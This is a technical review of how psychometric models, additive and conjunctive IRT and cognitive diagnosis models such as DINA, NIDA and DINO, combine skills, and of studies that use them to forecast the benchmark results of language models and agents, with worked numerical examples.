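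Researchers can fix the axes by deciding beforehand which abilities each question uses. They record this in a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each question and a column for each ability, and set a question's weight to zero for every ability it isn't marked as using. If enough questions use only one ability, the axes can no longer move. For example, switching to sums and differences of the abilities would change the weights of a question that uses only the first ability from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), but its second weight has to be zero.

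This gives each ability a name, but the names are accurate only if the table is. Ackerman, Gierl and Walker (2003), in *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests*, examined 6,000 pupils' answers to a 35-question mathematics test from Alberta. Two experienced reviewers judged that all the questions required general mathematical ability and that six also required spatial ability. One statistical test found those six distinct from the rest, but two methods that grouped questions by the pupils' answers never put the six in a group of their own.

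### Additive models of language models

Researchers have fitted additive and related models to language models mainly to predict benchmark results without running every test. The predictions are often good, but most of these studies did not check whether another way of combining abilities would predict as well.

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a Q-matrix with 35 mathematical abilities, ranging from knowledge of polynomials to diagnosing errors. A language model matched the abilities to the questions in three benchmarks, and experts checked a 10% sample. The researchers estimated the abilities of 41 language models from 90% of a benchmark's questions and then predicted the models' answers to the remaining 10%. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.89, and between 0.77 and 0.86 when they estimated the abilities on one benchmark and predicted answers on another.

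These figures provide little evidence about whether abilities combine additively, because the formula passes the abilities through a neural network that ensures only that more ability never lowers a forecast. Such a network can represent a weighted sum, but it can also approximate a rule that requires every ability.

The comparison with simpler methods was also undemanding. The researchers assigned the same difficulty to every unseen question, so a model with a single ability made the same forecast for all of them and scored exactly 0.5. Beating that score shows that the Q-matrix helps predict which questions a language model will answer correctly, but it may do so partly because some topics are harder for every model. The study did not test another rule for combining skills.

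In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used a strictly additive formula. It adds a general ability, which counts on every question, to a weighted sum of more specific abilities. They collected 65 language models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. In each test, they fitted the formula to 55 models and used it to predict the results of the other ten.

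Given a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, the method predicted that model's accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. With 128 questions, the error was below 6 points. These errors are for a model's average score on a task, so they don't show how well the method predicts individual answers. The benchmarks also consist mostly of short questions, and Krumdick and colleagues warn that long tasks with tools may require other abilities.

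They compared their method with regression and with a model that has only one ability, but not with a rule that requires every ability. With 16 questions, the single-ability model did about as well as their method. A single factor explained almost 70% of the variation in the answers, so language models that are good at one kind of question tend to be good at the others.

Yao and colleagues argue that a single measure of ability is nevertheless not enough, because stronger language models often miss questions that weaker ones answer. Some of these reversals would happen by chance even if all the models lay on one scale. Better evidence is that when they tried to fit such a scale, many questions had weights near or below zero, which means that models with more overall ability were no more likely to answer them correctly. Their formula is also a weighted sum of abilities minus a difficulty,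 and they did not compare it with another way of combining abilities.

An agent usually faces tasks that nobody has tested before, so the tasks' weights and difficulty are unknown. Shang and colleagues estimate a question's weights from its text. They tried this method on 11 sets of questions, training on 80% of each set and testing on the rest. Within a set, the method was good at ranking the questions that a given language model would answer correctly above those it would miss. When they trained on one set and tested on another, the rankings were mostly close to chance.

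Even the good results somewhat overstate the method's performance. Shang and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each language model and reported the 90th percentile, which only the best tenth of the results exceed. They compared their method with a single-ability model and with a regression on the text, which also adds its terms, but not with a rule that requires every ability.

### Adding a language model and its scaffold

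*Agent Psychometrics* applies the additive rule to agents. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, divide an agent into a language model and a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. Each part has its own ability, and the chance of success is

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − difficulty)

This makes it possible to forecast the results of a new combination when other agents have already used each part. For these combinations, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Forecasts that used only each task's average success rate among other agents scored 0.852 and 0.839. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from information about the tasks, and some from information about the agent.

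The sum is also a useful first estimate of a new agent's ability. On SWE-bench Verified, its average error was 0.79 before the agent had attempted any tasks. Without the sum, Ge and colleagues needed results from about ten randomly chosen tasks to estimate ability as accurately. An error of 0.79 can still turn a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of 69%.

Unlike the other studies, this one tested rival rules. Ge and colleagues hid some of the results on SWE-bench Verified and predicted them with different formulas:

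| How the two abilities combine | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sum | 0.939 |
| Larger of the two | 0.937 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.937 |
| Product, with an adjusted sign | 0.933 |
| Harmonic mean, with an adjusted sign | 0.815 |

The sum predicted the results best, but only by 0.002 over a rule in which the weaker part alone determines the forecast. The two rules did almost equally well even though a good scaffold can make up for a poor language model under the sum but not under the other rule.

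All of these formulas combine abilities before converting them to a probability, so even the "product" formula does not multiply success rates. A language model and its scaffold are parts of an agent, not skills that a task requires. Ge and colleagues add that their formula may stop working as developers train language models together with specialized scaffolds. A language model might then perform much better with its own scaffold than the sum predicts.

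### How an additive model can fit when every skill is essential

Different rules can make almost the same predictions when most agents are about equally good at every skill. Suppose that a task requires two skills and that success at one makes success at the other neither more nor less likely. The true chance of success is then the product of the two success rates. An analyst who doesn't know this fits an additive model, with weights of 0.64 and a difficulty of 1.2:

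| Abilities | True chance of success | Additive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and −1 | 7% | 8% |
| 0 and 0 | 25% | 23% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 39% | 36% |
| 1 and 1 | 53% | 52% |
| 2 and 2 | 78% | 80% |
| 2 and −1 | 24% | 36% |
| 3 and −2 | 11% | 36% |

The additive forecasts are within 3 percentage points of the truth for the five balanced agents but much too high for the two specialists. If few agents are specialists, these errors will hardly affect the model's overall accuracy, and the analyst may conclude that the skills combine additively.

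The large common factor that Krumdick and colleagues found suggests that many language models have fairly balanced skills, at least on short benchmark questions. An additive model could therefore predict their answers well even if the questions required every skill. But an agent that relied on an additive model would be overconfident on the tasks where one weak skill is most likely to make it fail.

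Specialists' answers can reveal such errors only on questions that use both skills. Questions that use only one skill help measure that ability but can't show how abilities combine.

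## Conjunctive combination, where every skill is required

Psychometricians use conjunctive, or noncompensatory, rules for tasks with a step that an agent cannot avoid. Some use abilities, as the additive rule does, and others use mastery, where an agent either has a skill or lacks it.

### One probability for each skill

J. B. Sympson presented a conjunctive model at a 1977 conference. Susan Embretson, then publishing under the name Whitely, developed a similar one in 1980, and *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* later extended it to broad achievement tests. The idea is that people answer some questions in stages, so someone who makes a mistake at the first stage will probably get the question wrong, however good they are at the last.

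Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*, describe Embretson's model as a set of subtasks that must all succeed. Each subtask has its own ability and its own difficulty. With two skills, the formula is

P = σ(θ1 − b1) × σ(θ2 − b2)

Here b1 and b2 are the difficulties of the task's demands on the first and second skills. The additive formula has only one difficulty, for the whole task. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the subtasks are independent for an agent with given abilities.

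The specialist from the previous section has abilities of 2 and −1, and the balanced agent has 0.5 and 0.5. With all difficulties at 0, the rules give these forecasts:

| Rule | Specialist | Balanced agent |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Product | 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24 | 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.39 |
| Minimum | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The product gives the balanced agent a clearly higher forecast than the specialist. The specialist's forecast cannot exceed 0.27 while its second ability stays at −1, no matter how much its first ability improves. The agent with abilities of 6 and −5, which also got 0.73 from the additive rule, gets less than 0.01 from the product.

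The product, unlike the additive rule, gives a reason to work on the weaker skill. Raising the specialist's first ability by one unit lifts its forecast from 0.24 to 0.26, while raising its weaker second ability by the same amount lifts the forecast to 0.44.

A specialist can be a better choice than a balanced agent when a task demands little of the second skill. If the difficulty for that skill is very low, at −2, the specialist's forecast is 0.64 and the balanced agent's is 0.58. Someone who uses the product rule therefore needs to know how hard the task is for each skill separately, which the additive rule doesn't require.

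Researchers still use the product when they think one skill cannot make up for a lack of another. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) combines it with a model of how abilities change over time. *A Multidimensional IRT Approach for Dynamically Monitoring Ability Growth* presents the product and the additive rule as alternatives for practice software that tracks several abilities. Huang and colleagues applied both rules to language models' answers to planning questions.

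### The product and the minimum

The minimum rule uses only the success rate for the weakest skill. The product of the skills' success rates is never higher than the minimum, and the gap grows with the number of skills. If a task needs three skills and an agent has a 62% chance at each, the minimum is 62%, but the product is about 24%.

If an analyst splits one skill into two that always succeed or fail together, the product also falls because it includes the same risk twice, while the minimum stays the same.

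The two rules also differ in whether strength in one skill can make up for any weakness in another. Under the product, it can to some extent. An agent with abilities of 0 and 1.24 has the same forecast as the balanced agent, 0.39. But an agent with a second ability of −1 could not reach 0.39 however strong its first skill was. Some psychometricians therefore call the product partially compensatory or partially noncompensatory, and others simply call it noncompensatory. Under a fully noncompensatory rule, strength in one skill cannot offset weakness in another at all. The minimum is one example, since improving any skill except the weakest does not change the forecast.

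*Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models* (2016) examines the product and another intermediate rule, which adds a term for the two abilities multiplied together to the additive formula. The study simulated answers from each of these two rules, then fitted both rules and the additive rule to the answers. The best fit usually came from either the rule that had generated the answers or the additive rule, which had generated none of them.

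### The Q-matrix

Models that replace abilities with mastery are called cognitive diagnosis models because they are used to find out which skills a test taker lacks.

Junker and Sijtsma illustrate that purpose with data from 417 primary school children who compared sticks, disks and balls. A child might learn that stick A is shorter than B and that B is shorter than C, then have to work out how A compares with C. A model with a single ability fitted the results well, but it could only rank the children. A teacher would want to know whether a particular child had trouble reasoning about weight or keeping three facts in mind.

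To find out, an analyst needs a Q-matrix, in which 1 marks a skill that a question requires and 0 marks one that it doesn't. Liu, Xu and Ying (2018), in *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models*, give a small example:

| Question | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 × 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (2 + 3) × 2 | 1 | 1 |

If pupils need every skill a question involves to answer it, and they never guess or make careless mistakes, a pupil who can only add will answer just the first question correctly. One who can only multiply will answer just the second, and one who can do both will answer all three.

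Even this table depends on an assumption about how pupils solve the problems. A pupil who has never learned to multiply can solve 5 × 2 by adding 5 and 5, so whether the entry for multiplication is correct depends on the method the pupil uses.

### Slips, guesses and three ways to combine skills

Real answers never follow a Q-matrix exactly, so the models include errors. The simplest conjunctive model is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It has two numbers for each question, a slip probability s and a guess probability g:

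- An agent that has every required skill succeeds with probability 1 − s.
- An agent that lacks at least one required skill succeeds with probability g.

In DINA, lacking one required skill has the same effect as lacking all of them, and skills that the question doesn't require have no effect. Chung and Johnson (2018), in *An MCMC Algorithm for Estimating the Q-matrix in a Bayesian Framework*, add the condition that 1 − s is greater than g. Without it, a fitted model can imply that having the required skills makes success less likely.

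NIDA, short for "noisy inputs, deterministic 'and' gate", models errors separately for each skill. An agent that has a skill can still make a mistake when using it, and an agent that lacks the skill can still get that part right by luck. The task succeeds only if every part does, so NIDA multiplies together one probability for each required skill. It is the closest of these models to the product of abilities.

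DINO replaces the "and" in DINA with "or". An agent succeeds with probability 1 − s if it has at least one of the listed skills, and its chance drops to g only if it has none of them.

Suppose that a task lists two skills, and an examiner believes that an agent has the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6, independently of each other. The agent then has both skills with probability 0.54, exactly one with probability 0.42 and neither with probability 0.04. With a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2, the models predict:

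| | Has neither skill | Has exactly one | Has both | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of this case** | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.54 | |
| **Chance of success** | | | | |
| DINA | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.578 |
| NIDA | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.515 |
| DINO | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.872 |

The DINA forecast is 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.2 = 0.578, and the DINO forecast is 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.872. Both models use the same skill probabilities and error rates, so the forecasts differ only because of the 42% chance that the agent has just one of the skills.

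Guessing explains why the DINA forecast is higher than 0.54, the probability that the agent has both skills. It also keeps the forecast above zero when a skill is missing. If the examiner learned that the agent lacked the second skill, the forecast would be 0.20, because under the model one in five such agents succeeds anyway.

That assumption is reasonable for a multiple-choice question with five options, but much less so for a long task, such as a software repair that has to pass hidden tests. With a guess probability of 0, the DINA forecast in the example would be 0.486. An agent that took its guess probability from a multiple-choice benchmark would therefore overestimate its chance of success on such a repair.

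Whether a model allows errors once per task or at each skill matters more as tasks get longer. If a task requires ten skills, the agent has each with probability 0.9, and the slip and guess probabilities stay the same, DINA gives a forecast of 0.44 because it allows only one slip for the whole task. NIDA gives 0.16 because it allows a slip at every skill. Errors at each step seem more realistic for an agent that has to carry out many steps.

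The names "slip" and "guess" can also mislead. Junker and Sijtsma warn that real slips and guesses "might be the least important reason" for unexpected answers. Other reasons include unclear wording, a wrong Q-matrix and a different method of solving the problem. In the study of schoolchildren, the disks differed so visibly in size that children seem to have compared some of them by eye. The researchers had asked for explanations and did not count these answers as correct reasoning. A diagnosis model given only the answers would have classified them as lucky guesses.

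### Models that give every combination its own effect

An analyst who doesn't know which rule applies can use a more general model and infer the rule from the answers. The two best known are G-DINA, the generalized DINA model, and LCDM, the log-linear cognitive diagnosis model. Both can give every combination of the required skills its own chance of success, so a question that requires two skills has four probabilities.

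LCDM expresses these numbers as effects on the log-odds of success:

log-odds = λ0 + λ1·α1 + λ2·α2 + λ12·α1·α2

Here α1 is 1 if the agent has the first skill and 0 if not, and α2 is defined the same way for the second. λ0 sets the chance of success with neither skill, λ1 and λ2 are the effects of each skill alone, and λ12 is an effect that applies only when the agent has both. *Evaluating WAIC and PSIS-LOO for Bayesian Diagnostic Classification Model Selection* (2024) explains that the pattern of these effects determines whether the model is compensatory. G-DINA usually expresses the effects as changes in the probability itself, but when every effect is included, the two models can describe the same chances of success.

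The simpler models are special cases. These effects reproduce the example above, together with an additive model for mastered skills called CRUM, the compensatory reparameterized unified model:

| Model | λ0 | λ1 | λ2 | λ12 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | −1.39 | 0 | 0 | 3.58 | 0.578 |
| NIDA | −3.18 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.30 | 0.515 |
| CRUM | −1.39 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0 | 0.746 |
| DINO | −1.39 | 3.58 | 3.58 | −3.58 | 0.872 |

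In DINA, neither skill has any effect without the other. In DINO, either skill alone brings the full benefit, and a negative interaction effect cancels the benefit of adding the second. In CRUM, each skill has the same effect on the log-odds whether or not the agent has the other. With these numbers, an agent with one skill succeeds 60% of the time.

The word "compensatory" is confusing here because papers apply it to different models. *The Impact of Item Calibration Error* uses it for CRUM, where skills add up. *International Comparative Study of Statistics Learning Trajectories Based on PISA Data* calls DINO the most famous compensatory model and gives the example of insomnia, which either anxiety or depression can cause. In the example above, the two models' forecasts differ by 13 percentage points.

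General models need more data because a question with K skills has 2^K combinations. A single question with four skills requires 16 numbers, and few test takers may have some of the combinations. For small groups of test takers, *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method for Small-Scale Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* instead takes a weighted average of the predictions of the "and" and "or" rules. The weight indicates which rule is closer to the answers.

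### Diagnosis models of language models

In SkillEval, the largest of these studies, Arda and colleagues analyzed 3,811 language models' answers to 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. Their model represents mastery of each of 100 skills as a number between 0 and 1. As in *Beyond Scores*, a neural network turns these numbers into a forecast, so SkillEval can approximate a conjunctive rule, an additive one or something in between. The researchers chose not to use DINA because it assumes every listed skill is essential and mastery is all-or-nothing.

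Two questions show how the rule can vary. Arda and colleagues divided the language models according to which of the question's two skills they had mastered and compared their success rates:

| Skills mastered | Tracking a series of book trades | Writing with a word limit and an Urdu dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74% | 93% |
| First only | 33% | 97% |
| Second only | 22% | 42% |
| Neither | 10% | 12% |

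Arda and colleagues call the first question conjunctive and the second compensatory, meaning that either skill is enough. The first label fits fairly well, although DINA would predict the same success rate in the last three rows. The second label is doubtful. Language models that had mastered only the Urdu skill succeeded less than half as often as those that had mastered only the word limit, so the question seems to depend mainly on the word limit. These are also only two of thousands of questions.

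The choice of rule may have mattered little for most purposes in this study, because questions had an average of only 1.5 skills after similar skills were merged. When a question has one skill, all the rules give the same result because there is nothing to combine.

SkillEval's AUROC for individual answers was 0.817 when it was trained on other language models' answers to the same questions. A model with a single ability scored higher, at 0.862, because it learned a separate difficulty for each question, while SkillEval estimated difficulty from the text. On new questions, SkillEval's AUROC was 0.722, compared with about 0.75 for a competing method that let every question draw on all of its unnamed abilities.

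SkillEval was better than the competing method at forecasting a language model's average score. On new questions from the mathematics benchmark MATH, its predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with the real scores, compared with 0.852 for the other method. Its skill estimates also stayed almost the same when the researchers retrained it, unlike the other method's estimates of unnamed abilities. Using SkillEval to choose a language model for each question gave 65.7% correct answers, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest model.

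Another test is closer to an agent forecasting its own success. Arda and colleagues took 200 language models that SkillEval had not seen and estimated their skills from varying numbers of answers. With no answers, SkillEval treated each one as average in every skill and ranked which questions a given language model would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.682. With 7,618 answers from each, the AUROC rose only to 0.693. Almost all the ranking came from how hard the questions looked, and very little from each language model's skill profile. The answers did improve predictions of overall scores, reducing the average error from 9.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

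SkillEval also did no better than chance (AUROC 0.469) on two of the five benchmarks when the researchers left them out of the training data. One reason is that 15 of the 100 skills then appeared in none of the training questions.

Liu, Xu and Gu chose DINA because multi-step mathematics problems often require several skills at once. They fitted it to 2,765 language models and 903 competition-style problems, after removing problems and language models with success rates below 5%. Language models that lacked a required skill succeeded about 15% of the time on average, while those that had every required skill succeeded about half the time.

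A failure rate that high is hard to explain as carelessness. It was highest on the hardest problems, so the "slips" probably reflect difficulty that the 28 skills do not capture. The high failure rate also limits the model's forecasts, which on a typical problem all lie between about 0.15 and 0.5, even for a language model that has mastered every skill.

Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, tested 30 language models on 210 questions covering 70 concepts from a Chinese accounting exam. They write that an answer reflects whether a model has all the skills that a question requires, but their formula is not conjunctive because it adds up contributions from a set of hidden skills.

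The formula also can't produce forecasts below 50%, because it applies the logistic function to a sum that can't be negative. Entering success rates in place of abilities has the same effect. The procedure Kuang and colleagues used to fit the model leaves out the logistic function, so it doesn't have this limit.

Their results also show that the number of skills a model has mastered is a poor predictor of its accuracy. GLM4 had 40 concepts with a mastery probability above 0.9, the most of any model tested, but answered only 63% of the questions correctly. A version of Doubao had 34 such concepts and answered 84% correctly.

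### When the list of skills is wrong

All of these models depend on the Q-matrix. Chung and Johnson note that human experts can overlook skills or disagree about them. Asking a language model to write the Q-matrix introduces further errors.

The language model sometimes listed a skill that a question doesn't require, an error that SkillEval's human annotators found in about one in six pairings. It could also omit a required skill, but the annotators could not find omissions because they saw only the skills the model had listed.

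Merging similar skills can also group unrelated questions. SkillEval's group for judging whether nested statements are true contains both puzzles about liars and a story that tests judgments about what caused an event. An agent's record on the puzzles may be of little use in predicting its success on the story.

The list of skills can also depend on whether the language model is given a worked solution. Arda and colleagues had a model name the skills for 2,470 questions with and without one. The two sets of labels overlapped by 0.37, where 1 means identical wording. Even two runs without the solution overlapped by only 0.73. Some of these differences are different names for the same skill, and a second language model did not clearly favor the labels produced with the solution or those produced without it.

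Liu, Xu and Gu first used a computer to group the problems by the text of their questions and solutions. One problem was about two quadratic equations that share a root. Its solution contains the equation r³ = 1, and the computer put it in a group about complex numbers. The language models' answers suggested that the problem instead required solving equations and finding the range of functions. The researchers read the solution and agreed that it needs no calculations with complex numbers.

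The effect of such errors on a forecast depends on the rule. Return to the agent that has skill A with probability 0.9 and skill B with probability 0.6, and suppose that the task requires both. An unnecessary skill C, which the agent has with probability 0.5, might also appear on the list:

| Skills listed | DINA forecast | DINO forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A (B is missing) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| A and B (correct) | 0.58 | 0.87 |
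| A, B and C (C is unnecessary) | 0.39 | 0.89 |

Under DINA, each extra skill can only lower the forecast, so leaving out a required skill makes the agent overconfident and adding an unnecessary one makes it underconfident. SkillEval's instructions were to list two to four skills per question. If an agent had a 90% chance of success on each skill and multiplied these chances, its forecast would be 81% with two skills and 66% with four. The wording of the instructions could therefore change the forecast by 15 percentage points for the same task.

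These figures assume that the slip and guess probabilities stay the same. Estimating them from other agents' answers can hide the error. Suppose the analyst lists only A, and 60% of the agents that have A also have B. Agents with both skills succeed 90% of the time and those with only A succeed 20% of the time, so agents that have A succeed 62% of the time on average. The analyst will conclude that the slip probability is 38%, when it is actually 10%.

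With that estimate, the forecast for the agent in the example is 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.578, the same as with the correct list. But the model now forecasts 0.62 for every agent that has A, when the true chance is either 0.90 or 0.20. The forecasts are still calibrated on average, but they no longer distinguish the agents likely to succeed from those likely to fail. Skills missing from the list may be one reason for the high failure rates that Liu, Xu and Gu found among language models with every listed skill.

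A wrong Q-matrix can also lead to mistakes about which skills a person has, as Liu, Xu and Ying warn. If a test question requires A and B but the matrix lists only A, an agent that fails for lack of B will appear to lack A. The agent may then give a poor forecast for a task that needs only A, even if the list of skills for that task is correct.

Other agents' answers can help correct a Q-matrix, as they did for the problem about quadratic equations. But the correction depends on the assumed rule for combining skills. A correction based on DINA will add or remove skills to make the answers fit DINA, even if the skills combine in another way. A new task has no answers yet, so an agent has to rely on a list of skills that it or another language model wrote from the task description alone.

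## Which rule fits the answers of language models

Researchers who analyze language models usually choose a rule before looking at the answers. For example, Liu and colleagues assumed DINA, and Krumdick and colleagues assumed that abilities add up. Huang and colleagues fitted a conjunctive rule and an additive rule to the same answers, and the conjunctive rule predicted them better. But their additive rule was so restricted that it amounted to a model with a single ability, which weakens the result as evidence about how skills combine.

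### Two abilities in planning

The study by Huang and colleagues, published in July 2026, uses ACPBench Hard, a benchmark of 1,040 questions about planning in small formal worlds, such as one where airplanes carry packages between cities. The questions are split equally among eight types. Some are local and ask, for instance, which actions are possible now, what an action would change, or where a plan first goes wrong. Others cover everything that could ever happen and ask, for example, whether a fact can ever become true or an action can ever become possible.

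Models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families answered each question in three ways: directly, after step-by-step reasoning, and inside an agent program that let them keep notes in files. The comparison of rules used nine models, and each combination of model and method counted as a separate respondent, for a total of 27 respondents.

The researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest:

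| Abilities | Rule | Loss on hidden answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing to combine) | 0.357 | 84.7% |
| 2 | additive | 0.353 | 84.7% |
| 2 | conjunctive | 0.325 | 86.1% |
| 3 | additive | 0.352 | 84.6% |
| 3 | conjunctive | 0.321 | 86.2% |
| 4 | additive | 0.352 | 84.6% |
| 4 | conjunctive | 0.319 | 86.3% |

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what happened. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.357 corresponds to a typical probability of 70.0%, and a loss of 0.325 to 72.3%. Accuracy measures only how often the model gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the alternative.

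A model with four conjunctive abilities predicted the answers best, but going from one ability to two gave 85% of the improvement, so Huang and colleagues chose two. They call one operational reasoning, which the local questions mainly require, and the other structural enumeration, the ability to work through everything that could happen.

The two abilities responded very differently to larger models and longer reasoning. The researchers estimated these effects with a regression:

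| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Agent program with notes | +1.97 | −1.19 |

To find out why structural enumeration did not improve, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B different kinds of help. On questions about whether a fact can ever become true, the model was right 57% of the time with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A complete, verified list of the facts that can become true raised this to 70%. When the model had to write a program to work out the possibilities, its accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the world incorrectly. The final answer was right in all 325 cases, across all question types, where the program's results were right, so the model could use a list of possibilities even though it often couldn't produce one.

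In one failure, the model had to name an action that could never become possible, such as unloading a package from an airplane at a place without an airport. It named a flight that was possible immediately, because it had mistaken one of the airports for an ordinary location.

The explanation is incomplete. The complete lists hardly helped on the other two types of question that most require structural enumeration. Accuracy went from 54% to 52% on one and from 7% to 10% on the other. A more general method, in which the model analyzed its failures and tried again, raised the estimate of structural enumeration about as much as the lists did. The quarter of questions that demanded the most structural enumeration were also too hard to measure progress on, since Qwen3.5-27B got 1% of them right with the agent program.

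### What the planning result supports

The additive formula in this study gives every ability a weight of 1 on every question, so the forecast depends only on the sum of the abilities, which a single number can represent. The specialist with abilities of 2 and −1 and the balanced agent with 0.5 and 0.5 would get the same forecast on each of the 1,040 questions. The additive model with two abilities is therefore equivalent to the one-ability model, as are the versions with three or four. The small improvement from 0.357 to 0.353 probably arose because splitting one number into two loosened the limits that the fitting procedure places on it.

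The study thus compared a model with one ability to a model that combines several abilities conjunctively. A fair additive alternative would have used separate weights for each question, so that local questions could depend on operational reasoning and the others on structural enumeration.

Such a rival model might have done well, because several question types are hard in only one respect. For example, finding the first mistake in a plan has a difficulty of 1.51 for operational reasoning and −1.64 for structural enumeration. Most respondents have enough structural enumeration ability for this type of question, so the product is close to a formula that uses only operational reasoning. The conjunctive model may have fit better largely because it let different questions depend on different abilities, which a model with weights could also do.

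The product rule has another advantage that has little to do with combining skills. If respondents barely differ in structural enumeration, the factor for that skill is about the same for all of them on any given question. This caps the success rate for that question. A model with one ability has no such cap, so it fits poorly when even the strongest respondents keep failing some questions.

The statistical support for two abilities is also mixed. Huang and colleagues used two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which balance fit against a penalty for extra parameters. BIC's penalty grows with the number of observations, and their published values imply that they entered 9, the number of models, instead of 27, the number of respondents. BIC would favor a single ability with any number above 9, and by a wide margin with 27. AIC, which doesn't depend on this number, still favors two conjunctive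 abilities, as do the predictions of hidden answers.

In another check, the researchers shuffled the question types or the answers 1,000 times, and the model always fitted the shuffled data worse than the real data. This shows that the question types matter, but it doesn't show which rule combines the abilities.

The respondents and questions behind the hidden answers also appeared in the training data, so the test doesn't show how well either rule would forecast results on a new task. The 27 respondents were only nine models, each counted three times. None of the models had more than 27 billion parameters, and the much stronger proprietary models of 2026 may not share their weakness in structural enumeration. All the questions came from one benchmark, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its division into types may have shaped the two abilities they found. They also give no margin of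 error for the difference between 84.7% and 86.1%.

The study is reasonable evidence that a single ability can't explain these models' planning. It is still unclear whether strength in one of the two abilities can make up for weakness in the other.

### The weakest link in pairs of capabilities

*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides earlier evidence for a conjunctive rule, using broader capabilities. It tested 17 language models on seven capabilities and seven pairs of them, such as coding that requires reading very long documents. Experts wrote 100 prompts for each capability and each pair. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5, using three human-rated responses as examples, and the researchers converted the averages to a 100-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at about 0.70 with human ratings.

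In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two capabilities differed by more than 3 points. In 38 of these, its score on tasks combining both was below either score. In the other 20, it was between the two but closer to the lower one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the weakest capability limits performance.

Averages calculated from their published scores show how much the size of the effect depends on the pair:

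| Pair | Models | Pair's score minus score on the weaker capability |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use and coding | 3 | +4.1 |
| Tool use and reasoning | 3 | +2.7 |
| Coding and reasoning | 17 | +0.3 |
| Spanish and image recognition | 12 | −0.6 |
| Spanish and reasoning | 17 | −1.3 |
| Image recognition and reasoning | 12 | −5.0 |
| Long context and coding | 17 | −8.9 |

If the minimum rule were exactly right, every difference would be zero. The differences are close to zero for three pairs but not for the rest. Scores on tasks that combine tool use and coding are higher than the rule predicts, so these tasks either required less skill with tools than the tool-use prompts did or let strength in coding make up for some of the weakness in tool use.

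Prompt difficulty complicates the comparison. The prompts that combine Spanish and reasoning are translations of the reasoning prompts, so the problems are the same. Their score is close to that of the weaker capability. The prompts that combine long context and coding are new. The experts tried to keep the difficulty constant, but if these prompts were harder, an additive rule would also predict a lower score. The ratings measure quality, not success rates, so they can't show whether success rates multiply.

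Zhong and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they tried to change one capability at a time. They had GPT-4o write and repeatedly refine instructions meant to improve a given capability of Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude 3 Haiku was weaker at image recognition than at reasoning. Instructions about images raised its image recognition score by 3.7 points, lowered its reasoning score by 1.4, and raised its score on tasks that combine the two by 4.6. Instructions about reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points but lowered its image recognition score by 1.0 and its combined score by 3.5.

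In nine of the ten comparisons where one capability improved and the other got worse, the score on the pair moved in the same direction as the weaker capability. But Gemini 1.5 Flash improved by 6.2 points at image recognition, its weaker capability, while its score on tasks that combine image recognition and reasoning stayed the same. These are small changes on sets of 100 prompts, reported without margins of error. An additive rule with a large weight on image recognition could also produce the results for Claude 3 Haiku.

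Later studies neither confirm nor overturn the law. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on prompts with up to 12 instructions. With 12, the models followed every instruction only about 1 percentage point more often than the product of the separate success rates predicts. With fewer instructions, they also did so more often than the product predicts. A response passes this test only if it follows all the instructions, so the scoring makes the task conjunctive. The question about a word limit and an Urdu dialogue, which Arda and colleagues call compensatory, is at best a doubtful exception.

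### Why the rules are hard to tell apart

A formula from Spray, Davey and colleagues (1990), in *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*, contains both rules and shows exactly where they differ. It is simplest in terms of odds. If o1 and o2 are an agent's odds of success at the two skills, at the level the task demands, then

P = o1·o2 / (1 + o1·o2 + μ(o1 + o2))

When μ = 1, the formula gives the product of the two success rates. The four terms in the denominator are then proportional to the chances that both skills fail, both succeed, only the first succeeds, and only the second succeeds. When μ = 0, the last two terms are zero and the formula becomes the additive rule, which compares success at both skills with failure at both and ignores the cases where just one fails.

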